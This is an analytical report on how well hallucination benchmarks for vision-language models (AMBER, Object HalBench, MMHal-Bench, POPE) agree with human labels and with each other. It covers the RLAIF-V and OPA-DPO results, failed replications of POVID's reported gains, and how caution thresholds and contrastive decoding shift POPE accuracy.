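AMBER-d accuracy serves as the worked example. From the top row of the table down, the ranks by human labels are 1 to 8, and the ranks by AMBER-d accuracy are 1, 6, 7, 3, 5, 8, 2 and 4. The differences are 0, 4, 4, 1, 0, 2, 5 and 4, and their squares add up to 78. So

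$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 78}{8 \times (64 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{468}{504} \approx 0.07$$

The same calculation gives 0.64 for Object HalBench, 0.71 for the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate and 0.62 for RefoMB trustworthiness. (Three models share first place on MMHal-Bench, so each gets the average rank of 2.)

These numbers depend on some small differences. HA-DPO, Silkie, AMP-MEG and RLHF-V rank third to sixth by human labels, with hallucinations in 78, 79, 80 and 81 answers. An annotator who changed their mind about three answers could reorder them, so it's reasonable to treat all four as tied. The two RLAIF-V models are clearly the best by human labels and also lead on Object HalBench and RefoMB, which makes those benchmarks look more accurate than they may be for the other six models. The table shows how the coefficients change in each case.

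| Score compared with human labels | All eight models | Four close models tied | Without the RLAIF-V models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Object HalBench, response level | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| RefoMB trustworthiness | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| AMBER-d F1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| AMBER-d accuracy | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.31 |

AMBER-d comes last in every column, whether scored by accuracy or F1. But the gap between it and the free-form tests is less certain than 0.07 against 0.64 suggests. Across all eight models, F1 agrees with the human ranking noticeably better than accuracy does, and with so few models the 95% confidence intervals are very wide: about −0.7 to 0.7 around 0.07, and −0.1 to 0.9 around 0.64. In the last column, which excludes the two RLAIF-V models, Object HalBench and RefoMB barely predict the human ranking, although four of the remaining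 six models are so close that no benchmark could be expected to order them correctly.

The choice of metric also matters within MMHal-Bench. Its average score, which reflects informativeness as well as hallucination, correlates at only 0.45 with the human labels across the eight models.

Much of the disagreement between the human labels and the two older free-form tests comes from HA-DPO, which ranks third by human labels but seventh on both Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench. Without it, the coefficients for those tests rise to 0.86 and 0.96, while the coefficient for AMBER-d accuracy reaches only 0.18.

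HA-DPO's human score may be unreliable. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 60.4% of its MMHal-Bench answers, or 58 of 96. If GPT-4 was right, and it judged the same answers as the annotators, then the other 20 of the 78 faulty responses the annotators counted must be among the 50 Object HalBench descriptions. That is 40%, almost the same as HA-DPO's 39.9% on the full Object HalBench, which counts only wrong COCO objects. HA-DPO's descriptions would then contain hardly any errors of other kinds, which is unlikely. Either GPT-4 was too strict with this model or the annotators were too lenient.

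### Three models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B

A model's score depends on its base model as well as its preference training, and the eight models have several different bases. Silkie scored 82.2% on AMBER-d, only 0.3 points above its base model, Qwen-VL-Chat. RLAIF-V raised OmniLMM's score from 86.5% to 88.0%.

HA-DPO, POVID and RLAIF-V 7B all start from LLaVA-1.5-7B, so its scores are the baseline for all three. The table gives each model's change from that baseline in percentage points.

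| Model | Human labels | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | RefoMB | AMBER-d accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V 7B | −22.6 | −44.0 | −31.2 | +10.3 | +3.3 |
| HA-DPO | −13.7 | −14.6 | −3.1 | +3.0 | +1.7 |
| POVID | +0.7 | −6.4 | −7.3 | +7.5 | +9.4 |

POVID gained nearly three times as much on AMBER-d as RLAIF-V 7B did, yet annotators found hallucinations in 99 of its answers, compared with 98 of the base model's and 65 of RLAIF-V 7B's. Someone choosing a training method by AMBER-d accuracy would have picked POVID, the only one of the three methods that did not reduce the number of answers with hallucinations. Only Object HalBench ranks the three in the same order as the annotators.

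A later test with a different judge gives a similar result for POVID. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) introduced a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge, GPT-4o, also receives the image. On this version, *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 58% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 57% for POVID, a difference of about one answer, and 78% for LLaVA-RLHF, which ranked last by human labels. POVID's 7.3-point improvement under the text-only judge was therefore probably mostly judge error.

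POVID's gain on AMBER-d probably reflects a real and useful improvement in answering yes/no questions, but that improvement didn't carry over to open answers. This would be expected if the model uses partly separate processes to answer the two kinds of question. Conversely, RLAIF-V 7B improved greatly in the human evaluation but did worse than its base model on POPE in a later test.

AMBER-d accuracy tracks the human labels better among the nine models in the same results that had no preference training on feedback, with a correlation of 0.75. Four of these models have between 10 and 34 billion parameters, and they are the top four on both measures. Among the other five, which are LLaVA-1.5-7B and its variants, the correlation is −0.2. Similarly, in the original AMBER results, both formats ranked strong models above weak ones, but they ranked models of similar quality differently.

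### What Object HalBench leaves out

Object HalBench ranks the models fairly well but understates how often they hallucinate. In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues' human raters found hallucinations in 50 of RLHF-V's 96 answers on MMHal-Bench (52.1%). On MHumanEval, 81 of its 146 answers contained hallucinations. If both figures come from the same labels, 31 of the 50 long descriptions in MHumanEval contained a hallucination, a rate of 62%, compared with 12.2% on Object HalBench.

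Most of the gap comes from the kinds of error that each test counts. Annotators found wrong objects in 21.9% of RLHF-V's answers, about 32 of the 146. The other 49 faulty answers contained only wrong positions, numbers or other details, which Object HalBench does not count. GPT-4V is a more extreme case, with hallucinations in 37 of its 50 descriptions by the same calculation but an Object HalBench rate of 13.6%. It also mentioned about twice as many objects per answer as RLHF-V.

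RLHF-V produced fewer faulty long descriptions than GPT-4V (31 against 37) but many more faulty answers to the MMHal-Bench questions (50 against 30). GPT-4V ranks higher overall because those questions make up two thirds of MHumanEval. A different mix of prompts could have reversed the order, even if the annotators had made no mistakes.

### How much the human labels can show

MHumanEval's prompts all come from Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench, which gives those two benchmarks an advantage. An image that is hard for a model can count against it in both the human evaluation and the benchmark. MMHal-Bench benefits most because all its questions are in MHumanEval. RefoMB takes some of its images from MMHal-Bench. AMBER-d has its own images and a different answer format, so a low correlation means only that yes/no accuracy was a poor predictor of hallucination in these open answers, not that AMBER-d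 measures yes/no accuracy badly.

The scores also come from different rounds of testing. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Yu and colleagues reported human-labelled hallucination rates of 37.7% for RLAIF-V 7B and 29.5% for the 12B model. In the final version, the rates were 44.5% and 35.6%. Both models' AMBER-d scores stayed the same, so these were probably the same checkpoints with newly generated answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench also rose, from 51.0% to 63.5%, although the model had no further training.

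The scores of HA-DPO, POVID, LLaVA-RLHF, Silkie and RLHF-V did not change between the two versions, and the human labels for LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V match those in the 2023 RLHF-V paper. Yu and colleagues evidently reused earlier results for the rival models and retested only their own models and the base models. Nearly all the free-form results that changed got worse, so the rivals might also have done somewhat worse in a new test, which would make RLAIF-V's lead larger than the table shows. But a shift of 7 points between two tests of one model is more than three times the gap between HA-DPO and RLHF-V, which is another reason not to rely on the order of the middle-ranked models.

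Only Silkie and the two RLAIF-V models learned from AI feedback in the strict sense, so the comparison is better evidence about preference training in general than about AI feedback. Yu and colleagues developed three of the eight models, as well as RefoMB and MHumanEval.

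## Seven LLaVA-1.5 models retested under one protocol: the OPA-DPO results

The RLAIF-V comparison includes models built on different base models, and many of its scores come from earlier testing. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) largely avoided both problems by retesting public seven-billion-parameter checkpoints themselves. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next token, so chance doesn't affect the answers.

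The main table in the OPA-DPO paper also includes models without a public checkpoint, with scores copied from other papers. Without those, seven models remain: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-RLHF, HA-DPO, POVID, RLAIF-V, and the paper's own OPA and OPA-DPO. All seven have scores on AMBER-g, Object HalBench, MMHal-Bench and the 3,000 questions in POPE's adversarial setting.

### How OPA-DPO works

OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment, then DPO) begins with LLaVA-1.5 answering 4,800 prompts from RLAIF-V's training data. GPT-4V checks each answer sentence by sentence and rewrites the wrong sentences, changing as little as possible. Yang and colleagues then fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 on the corrected answers and on RLAIF-V's preferred answers to the same prompts, which produces the OPA model. Finally, they use DPO to train OPA to prefer both sets of answers to LLaVA-1.5's original ones, which produces OPA-DPO.

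The fine-tuning step is there because DPO penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point. GPT-4V's corrections often contain wording that LLaVA-1.5 would hardly ever produce. DPO's training signal from a pair weakens once the preferred answer has become much more likely than it was at the start, even if it is still too unlikely for the model to write. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the corrections makes them likely before DPO begins.

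Yang and colleagues checked this on 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO alone barely changed the probability the model assigned to them, while fine-tuning followed by DPO clearly raised it. The hallucination rates fit the same explanation. With the same 4,800 training examples, 22.6% of AMBER-g descriptions contained a hallucination after DPO alone, 23.2% after fine-tuning alone and 11.6% after both.

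The DPO stage also adds two terms. One trains the model to assign a lower probability to a good answer when 30% of the image's pixels are masked, which pushes it to use the image. The other discourages lowering the probability of preferred answers, something ordinary DPO allows.

### The scores

The table lists the models from best to worst by AMBER-g hallucination rate (Hal). Lower is better for that rate and for the response-level rate on Object HalBench, while higher is better for the other columns. All figures are percentages except the MMHal-Bench score, which runs from 0 to 6.

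| Model | AMBER-g Hal | AMBER-g Cover | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench score | POPE accuracy | POPE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 | 2.83 | 82.6 | 95.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 | 3.00 | 81.6 | 95.0 |
| OPA | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 | 2.41 | 82.5 | 95.4 |
| POVID | 34.3 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 2.08 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 | 2.01 | 84.9 | 89.1 |
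| HA-DPO | 35.6 | 52.1 | 54.0 | 1.89 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 46.6 | 53.2 | 58.0 | 1.88 | 80.0 | 87.2 |

RLAIF-V's training cuts the AMBER-g hallucination rate from 34.7% to 16.2% and the Object HalBench rate from 55.7% to 16.0%, but it also lowers POPE accuracy from 84.9% to 81.6%, which is about 100 more wrong answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had no preference training, has the highest POPE accuracy of the seven models, so POPE accuracy alone would suggest that none of the training methods is worth using. Its lead is only one question over HA-DPO and five over POVID.

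By Yang and colleagues' own figures, OPA-DPO's POPE accuracy is 2.3 points (about 70 questions) below the base model's, though they describe it as unchanged. The whole loss comes from the fine-tuning stage. DPO then halves the AMBER-g rate, from 23.2% to 11.6%, while POPE accuracy changes by two questions. A large change in what the model writes can therefore leave its yes/no accuracy almost unchanged.

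The free-form tests rank OPA-DPO and RLAIF-V differently. OPA-DPO leads on AMBER-g and on Object HalBench's response-level rate, while RLAIF-V leads on MMHal-Bench and on Object HalBench's mention-level rate (3.7% against 4.3%). In their abstract, Yang and colleagues report additional reductions of 13.26% on AMBER and 5.39% on Object HalBench for OPA-DPO. Each figure is the gap between the two models divided by the base model's rate. The gaps are 4.6 and 3.0 percentage points, and the second is about nine descriptions out of 300.

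### Rank correlations with the AMBER-g hallucination rate

The coefficients below are new calculations from the published scores. The last column leaves out OPA because OPA and OPA-DPO are two stages of one method.

| Score compared with AMBER-g Hal | All seven models | Without LLaVA-RLHF | Without OPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response level | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MMHal-Bench score | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
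| POPE precision | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Object HalBench, mention level | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| POPE accuracy | −0.11 | −0.77 | −0.03 |
| AMBER-g Cover | −0.79 | −0.66 | −1.00 |

With seven models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.11 runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, and the interval around 0.96 runs from about 0.8 to almost 1.

The three models that hallucinate least in their descriptions all have lower POPE accuracy than the next three. The coefficient for POPE accuracy is still close to zero (−0.11) because LLaVA-RLHF is last on both tests. Without that model, it is −0.77.

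There is good reason to leave LLaVA-RLHF out. Yang and colleagues list it under LLaVA-1.5-7B, but Sun and colleagues published it in September 2023, just before LLaVA-1.5 appeared. Their starting model was already weak on POPE, which probably explains much of LLaVA-RLHF's weakness there.

The 0.96 agreement among free-form tests is less impressive than it sounds, because the base model, POVID and HA-DPO are within 1.3 points of each other on AMBER-g and their order could easily be chance. The meaningful agreement is that three models improved a lot, two hardly changed, and LLaVA-RLHF did no better than the base model. This is still useful information, and POPE accuracy does not show it.

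### Answer format matters more than the scorer here

The type of scorer does not seem to be the main cause of disagreement. MMHal-Bench is the only free-form test here that uses a judge, yet its ranking has a correlation of 0.96 with AMBER-g's and 0.93 with Object HalBench's. Object HalBench and POPE are much more similar in design, since both use COCO images and check objects by rule, but the correlation between Object HalBench's response-level rate and POPE accuracy is −0.14.

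The RLAIF-V results show a similar pattern. Across the eight preference-trained models in those results, Object HalBench has a correlation of 0.78 with the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate but 0.02 with AMBER-d accuracy.

However, POPE precision comes from the same yes/no answers as POPE accuracy, and it agrees fairly well with the free-form tests. Accuracy also counts real objects that a model denies, while a hallucination rate doesn't count real objects that a description omits. Some of the apparent effect of answer format therefore comes from which mistakes the metric counts. The strongly negative coefficients for Cover, which rises when a description names more of the objects present, fit this explanation.

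The scorer can still matter in extreme cases. Yang and colleagues trained a version of OPA-DPO with five times the weight on the term that compares real and masked images. It had the lowest hallucination rates of all their 7B variants on the two rule-based tests, AMBER-g (9.3%) and Object HalBench (9.7%). But it did worst of the variants on MMHal-Bench, which uses a judge. Its score there dropped from 2.83 to 2.26, and its hallucination rate rose from 45% to 59%, close to the base model's 61%. The model had become so cautious that it left out most explanatory detail, and it got stuck repeating itself in 20.8% of its AMBER descriptions.

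Two features of the comparison probably make the free-form tests look more consistent than they are. Yang and colleagues compared settings for their own method, OPA-DPO, on AMBER-g, Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench, so they favoured a version that does well on all three. The three models that improved are also not independent, since OPA and OPA-DPO learned partly from RLAIF-V's preferred answers, and the conflict with POPE accuracy could in principle be specific to that data.

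### One checkpoint, two hallucination rates

Yu and colleagues tested several of the same models on Object HalBench for the RLAIF-V paper. Yang and colleagues used that team's evaluation code, so the results should be close. The table gives response-level hallucination rates in per cent, with LLaVA-RLHF in its 13-billion-parameter version because both papers include it.

| Model | RLAIF-V paper | OPA-DPO paper |
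|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| HA-DPO | 39.9 | 54.0 |
| POVID | 48.1 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 10.5 | 16.0 |

HA-DPO lowers the rate by 14.6 points in one paper and by 1.7 points, or five descriptions, in the other. It does much better than POVID in the first paper and slightly worse in the second. With 300 descriptions, each rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, too small to explain a gap of 14 points.

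The base model's rate is nearly the same in both papers, so the images and labels are unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely cause is how each team ran HA-DPO, such as the decoding method or the exact checkpoint. HA-DPO also shows no improvement on AMBER-g or MMHal-Bench in the retest, so the retest's results are at least consistent with each other. If Yu and colleagues ran HA-DPO under unusually favourable settings, their annotators may have read answers produced under those settings too, which would be another reason to doubt HA-DPO's third place in the human ranking.

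The mention-level rates are further apart. For the base model they are 27.8% in the RLAIF-V paper and 16.0% in the retest, although the share of descriptions containing a hallucination is almost the same. The two teams may have counted repeated mentions differently, or one team's descriptions may mention more objects. The four 7B models that both papers tested still rank in the same order on this metric (RLAIF-V, HA-DPO, POVID, base model). A score can therefore be useful for ranking models within one paper but misleading when compared with a score from another.

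Papers often set such scores side by side. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of 52.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B but took most of the rival models' scores from the RLAIF-V paper. Their table lists 40.4% for POVID and 8.5% for RLAIF-V, but the final version of the RLAIF-V paper lists 48.1% and 10.5%. In their table, POVID therefore appears to lower the base model's rate by 12 points, about twice the reduction in either paper that tested both models.

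### POVID's reported gains and the retest

POVID has the largest gap between its developers' results and those of later tests. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) used 17,000 answers from LLaVA's instruction data as the preferred answers. They made the rejected answers by having GPT-4V insert plausible errors into them, such as fishing poles in a boat that has none. A second training stage adds rejected answers that the model produces from a noisy copy of the image.

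The table shows results from four papers for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after this training. The first row uses CHAIR and the others use Object HalBench. For the last row, Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on POVID's data with ordinary DPO instead of testing the released checkpoint.

| Results from | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) | Hallucinated mentions (%) | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
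| Zhou and colleagues | 66.8 → 31.8 | 12.7 → 5.4 | 2.42 → 2.69 |
| Yu and colleagues | 54.5 → 48.1 | 27.8 → 24.4 | 1.86 → 2.08 |
| Yang and colleagues | 55.7 → 50.7 | 16.0 → 15.3 | 2.01 → 2.08 |
| Wu and colleagues | 52.3 → 48.9 | 25.5 → 22.4 | 2.36 → 2.15 |

In its own paper, POVID more than halved both hallucination rates. In the other three papers, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. In the retest on AMBER-g, that share fell even less, from 34.7% to 34.3%, or about four of 1,004 descriptions.

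Zhou and colleagues don't specify the number of images, the prompt, the maximum answer length or the decoding method for their CHAIR test, so nobody can match their protocol exactly. Their base-model scores suggest that their descriptions were longer than those in the retest. A larger share of their descriptions contained a hallucination (66.8% against 55.7%), but a smaller share of object mentions was wrong (12.7% against 16.0%). If errors were independent, those figures would imply about eight object mentions per description in their test and fewer than five in the retest. The estimate is rough because errors aren't independent and the two tests may count mentions differently.

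Length can explain why the starting scores differ, but it explains the size of the gain poorly. The share of wrong mentions, which depends much less on length, fell by 57% in the developers' test and by 4% in the retest.

Wu and colleagues trained their own model on the data and also got only a small gain, which makes a faulty public checkpoint a less likely explanation for the difference. Zhou and colleagues reported that the first stage of training alone, which uses only errors inserted by GPT-4V, cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 66.8% to 39.6%. Ordinary DPO on the same data should be roughly equivalent to this stage, but it lowered the rate by only 3.4 points.

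Three separate teams found small gains, and the annotators for the RLAIF-V paper found none. The large improvement probably depended on something specific to the original CHAIR test. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method might do little in general because GPT-4V invents the errors in the rejected answers, so the model learns to avoid mistakes it wasn't making and keeps many of its own.

POVID's reported POPE result is hard to compare with the retest for similar reasons. Zhou and colleagues report a rise from 85.9% to 86.9% in one table and a final score of 86.3% in another, but they don't name the POPE setting or say whether the scores are accuracy or F1. The retest used only POPE's adversarial questions, and accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%.

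MMHal-Bench has fixed questions, but the base model's score ranges from 1.86 to 2.42 across the four papers. That spread is twice POVID's reported improvement. Differences in the judge may explain part of it, since Zhou and colleagues name GPT-4V while the others used GPT-4, and OpenAI has updated GPT-4 over time.

Despite these problems, the POVID paper usefully compares other training data. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on three existing preference collections and compared the resulting models with the base model and POVID. Training on the human preferences behind LLaVA-RLHF reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination, measured by CHAIR, from 66.8% to 54.0%, but it also lowered the POPE score from 85.9% to 81.5%. Training on GPT-4V's ratings, the AI feedback behind Silkie, had a similar effect, with 56.3% on CHAIR and 83.7% on POPE. Neither collection comes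 from RLAIF-V, so this conflict between the two benchmarks is not specific to RLAIF-V's data.

It isn't inevitable either. RLHF-V's human-written corrections improved both scores, to 44.6% and 86.2%, and POVID also improved both in its developers' test. The two rankings of these five models have a correlation of 0.6.

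## Why accuracy on yes/no questions can fall when false claims fall: POPE

RLAIF-V hallucinated far less than its base model when describing images, but it gave about 100 more wrong answers on POPE in the retest by Yang and colleagues. It answered yes about absent objects much less often than the base model, but it answered no about present objects much more often, and accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

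### True-yes and false-yes rates

Half of POPE's questions are about objects present in the image, and half are about absent objects. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that the random, popular and adversarial settings all use the same 1,500 questions about present objects, so any difference in a model's accuracy between settings comes from the questions about absent objects.

Let t be the true-yes rate, the share of present objects that the model confirms (the same as recall). Let f be the false-yes rate, the share of absent objects that it confirms. Because the two halves are equal in size,

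$$\text{accuracy } A = \frac{t + 1 - f}{2}, \qquad \text{precision } P = \frac{t}{t+f}$$

Yang and colleagues published only accuracy and precision, but these two equations have two unknowns and can be solved:

$$t = \frac{P(2A-1)}{2P-1}, \qquad f = \frac{(1-P)(2A-1)}{2P-1}$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B has an accuracy of 84.93% and a precision of 89.10%, so t is 0.891 × 0.6986 ÷ 0.782, or 79.6%, and f is 9.7%. The table gives t and f, calculated the same way, for all seven models on the adversarial questions, in per cent.

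| Model | Accuracy | True-yes rate | False-yes rate | Yes-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 | 79.6 | 9.7 | 44.7 |
| HA-DPO | 84.9 | 78.1 | 8.3 | 43.2 |
| POVID | 84.8 | 79.3 | 9.8 | 44.6 |
| OPA-DPO | 82.6 | 68.3 | 3.1 | 35.7 |
| OPA | 82.5 | 68.4 | 3.3 | 35.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 81.6 | 66.7 | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 80.0 | 70.3 | 10.3 | 40.3 |

RLAIF-V wrongly answers yes about 53 absent objects, compared with 146 for the base model, but it correctly answers yes about only 1,000 of the 1,500 present objects, compared with 1,194. It makes 93 fewer false claims but misses 194 more objects, so it gets about 100 more questions wrong. RLAIF-V's answers are still better for someone who considers a false claim more than about twice as bad as a missed object.

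Yang and colleagues also attribute OPA-DPO's accuracy to fewer "yes" answers. They describe the result as higher accuracy on positive samples and lower accuracy on negative ones. If "positive" means the object is present and "negative" means it is absent, the calculated rates show the opposite.

The false-yes rate ranks the seven models in the same order as precision does, so its correlation with hallucination on AMBER-g is also 0.82.

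The same trade-off appears on a smaller scale in *Beyond Seeing* (2026), which reports adversarial POPE results for three variants of DPO. Precision rose from 89.9% to between 90.3% and 90.7%, recall fell from 79.1% to about 78%, and F1 fell by about 0.3 points.

### Shifting the base model's threshold

A model could answer "yes" less often because it has become worse at recognising objects or because it now demands more evidence. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by treating a "yes" as evidence that exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, here written with t and f:

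$$d' = z(t) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(t) + z(f)]$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes present objects from absent ones, and a higher c means it is more biased toward answering "no". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses the same measures for yes/no questions about whether two photographs show the same animal.

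From the base model to RLAIF-V, c rises from 0.23 to 0.69, while d′ only goes from 2.12 to 2.24. The threshold for answering yes seems to have risen a lot, while the ability to tell present objects from absent ones hardly changed. LLaVA-RLHF has a d′ of 1.80. It confirms fewer present objects than the base model but slightly more absent ones, which a higher threshold can't explain.

These values assume that the evidence for present and absent objects follows two normal curves of equal width, which may be false. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) tested the threshold explanation without that assumption. A model's log-odds for a question are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of "yes" to its probability of "no", and the model answers "yes" when its log-odds are above zero. Lee added the same constant to the base model's log-odds on every question, choosing it so that the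 base model answered "yes" as often as a given trained model.

For example, a 60% probability of "yes" corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. Adding a constant of −0.5 lowers them to −0.09, which changes the answer to "no". At a 90% probability, the log-odds fall from 2.2 to 1.7, so the answer stays "yes". The constant contains no information about any image and doesn't change the order of the questions from most to least likely "yes". Lee chose the constant using half of the images and measured accuracy on the other half.

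The table shows the adversarial results for four public checkpoints trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B. CHAIR-DPO learned from preferences based on CHAIR scores, and CSR learned from its own ratings of its answers, adjusted with an image-text matching model.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Yes-ratio (%) | Difference from shifted base (points) | Same answer as shifted base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.1 | 43.9 | – | – |
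| CSR | 85.1 | 43.7 | +0.02 | 99.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 84.8 | 42.3 | +0.08 | 98.2 |
| HA-DPO | 83.7 | 41.2 | −0.79 | 94.1 |
| RLAIF-V | 81.7 | 34.6 | −0.17 | 96.5 |

The shifted base model's accuracy was within 0.8 points of each checkpoint's in all three settings. It was within 0.2 points of RLAIF-V's, which was 3.4 to 5.6 points lower than the unmodified base model's.

In Lee's separate test of POVID, the adversarial yes-ratio instead rose from 43.9% to 48.3%, and accuracy stayed within 0.9 points of a base model shifted to the same yes-ratio. In the retest by Yang and colleagues, POVID's yes-ratio was almost the same as the base model's, so the two tests give different results for how training changed the threshold.

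Lee's results also show why RLAIF-V loses the most accuracy on random questions, the easiest setting. The true-yes rate is t = A + Y − ½ and the false-yes rate is f = Y − A + ½, where A is accuracy and Y is the yes-ratio. RLAIF-V's true-yes rate is 66.3% in every setting, compared with 79.0% for the base model. RLAIF-V lowers the false-yes rate from 8.8% to 2.9% on adversarial questions but only from 2.2% to 0.7% on random ones, where the base model already made few false claims, so the drop offsets less of the loss in true yeses.

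RLAIF-V's lower accuracy on POPE also depends on the even split between present and absent objects. Suppose an image contains 3 of COCO's 80 classes and a test asks about all 80, as POPE-C does. If the 77 absent classes are as easy as those in POPE's random setting, the base model would make about 2.3 errors per image and RLAIF-V about 1.6. RLAIF-V would then be more accurate than the base model, even though both models' error rates on present and absent objects are the same as on POPE.

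### What the threshold result means for perception

Lee's experiment is good evidence that RLAIF-V's lower POPE accuracy comes from caution rather than worse perception. It is weaker evidence that training changed nothing else, because RLAIF-V and the shifted base model still disagree on about 105 (3.5%) of the adversarial questions, and each is right on roughly half of them. POPE also can't measure how well a model uses the image when the prompt doesn't name the object, and Lee's separate tests on descriptions did find an image-dependent improvement in RLAIF-V.

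A model can hallucinate less in descriptions without having a higher threshold for answering yes on POPE. CHAIR-DPO and CSR also hallucinate much less in descriptions than the base model, but their yes-ratios barely changed.

A model may answer wrongly even when it has registered whether the object is there. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by POPE's lead author, reports a test on 500 COCO photographs from the models' training data, each with one object covered by a black patch. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" for 51% of the covered objects. But simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations for ordinary images correctly identified whether the object was visible in about 95% of the altered ones. The model's own answers were right about 81% of the time.

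A classifier trained on correct labels may find information that the model cannot use, so this doesn't prove that the model "knew" the answer. But the experiment does show that no single threshold would fix LLaVA-1.5. It answered "yes" far too often on these original and altered photographs (to 73% of the questions), but it answers "yes" too rarely on POPE's COCO questions.

### Accuracy gains from answering "yes" more often

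Accuracy can also rise while false claims become more common. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined contrastive decoding, which changes how a model chooses its words without retraining it. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model on the image and on a noisy copy, then combines the scores for each possible next word:

$$\text{new score} = (1+\alpha) \times \text{score with image} - \alpha \times \text{score with noisy copy}$$

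The noisy copy should make the model rely on guesses, which the subtraction then removes. Two related methods replace the noisy copy with a misleading instruction (ICD) or with only the parts of the image that the model attends to least (SID).

On POPE, the noisy copy mostly made the model answer "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of the random COCO questions with the real image and 28.2% with the noisy one. Subtracting a tendency towards "no" pushes the answer towards "yes", which helps if the model was answering "yes" too rarely. On adversarial questions about images from another collection, GQA, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

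Yin and colleagues compared the methods with two controls unrelated to hallucination. One added a request to answer "yes" if possible. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO images with greedy decoding. The true-yes and false-yes rates were calculated for this report from accuracy and yes-ratio. All figures are percentages.

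| Method | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial | True-yes rate | False-yes rate, random | False-yes rate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 83.6 | 76 | 2.1 | 9.0 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 81.9 | 85 | 7.8 | 21.2 |
| SID | 87.9 | 82.3 | 80 | 4.5 | 15.6 |
| Request for "yes" | 87.6 | 83.7 | 78 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6 | 83.6 | 84 | 4.6 | 16.5 |

VCD raises accuracy on random questions by 1.5 points but nearly quadruples the share of absent objects that the model confirms. The crude rule for close calls gains 2.5 points with fewer false claims. VCD also made descriptions worse, raising CHAIRs from 21.6% to 25.4%. Qian and colleagues' finding that VCD improved POPE accuracy but worsened CHAIR therefore seems much less puzzling.

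A second source of gains appears when the model samples its answer at random according to the probabilities. Contrastive methods include a filter that removes any word whose probability is below a fraction β of the most likely word's. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 was asked about a mobile phone that wasn't there and gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so plain sampling gets this wrong 8.8% of the time. With β at the usual 0.1, the cut-off is 9.1%, so the filter removes "yes" and sampling in effect becomes greedy decoding.

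Yin and colleagues tested the filter alone on questions about GQA images. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4% on the random setting, where full VCD reached 86.6%, and from 75.1% to 76.3% on the adversarial setting, where full VCD reached 76.4%. They conclude that the filter accounts for nearly all of the gains. Averaged over their three models and three settings, the filter alone accounts for about 70% of VCD's gain and outperforms both ICD and SID.

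In a follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of constant as Lee but searched for the value that gave the best accuracy. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's 9,000 COCO questions from 85.49% to 86.86%, a larger gain than any of the three contrastive methods produced. They appear to have chosen the constant using the same questions they scored, which inflates the gain a little. Their measurements inside the model are stronger evidence. VCD pushed 96.5% of the model's false "yes" answers further towards "yes".

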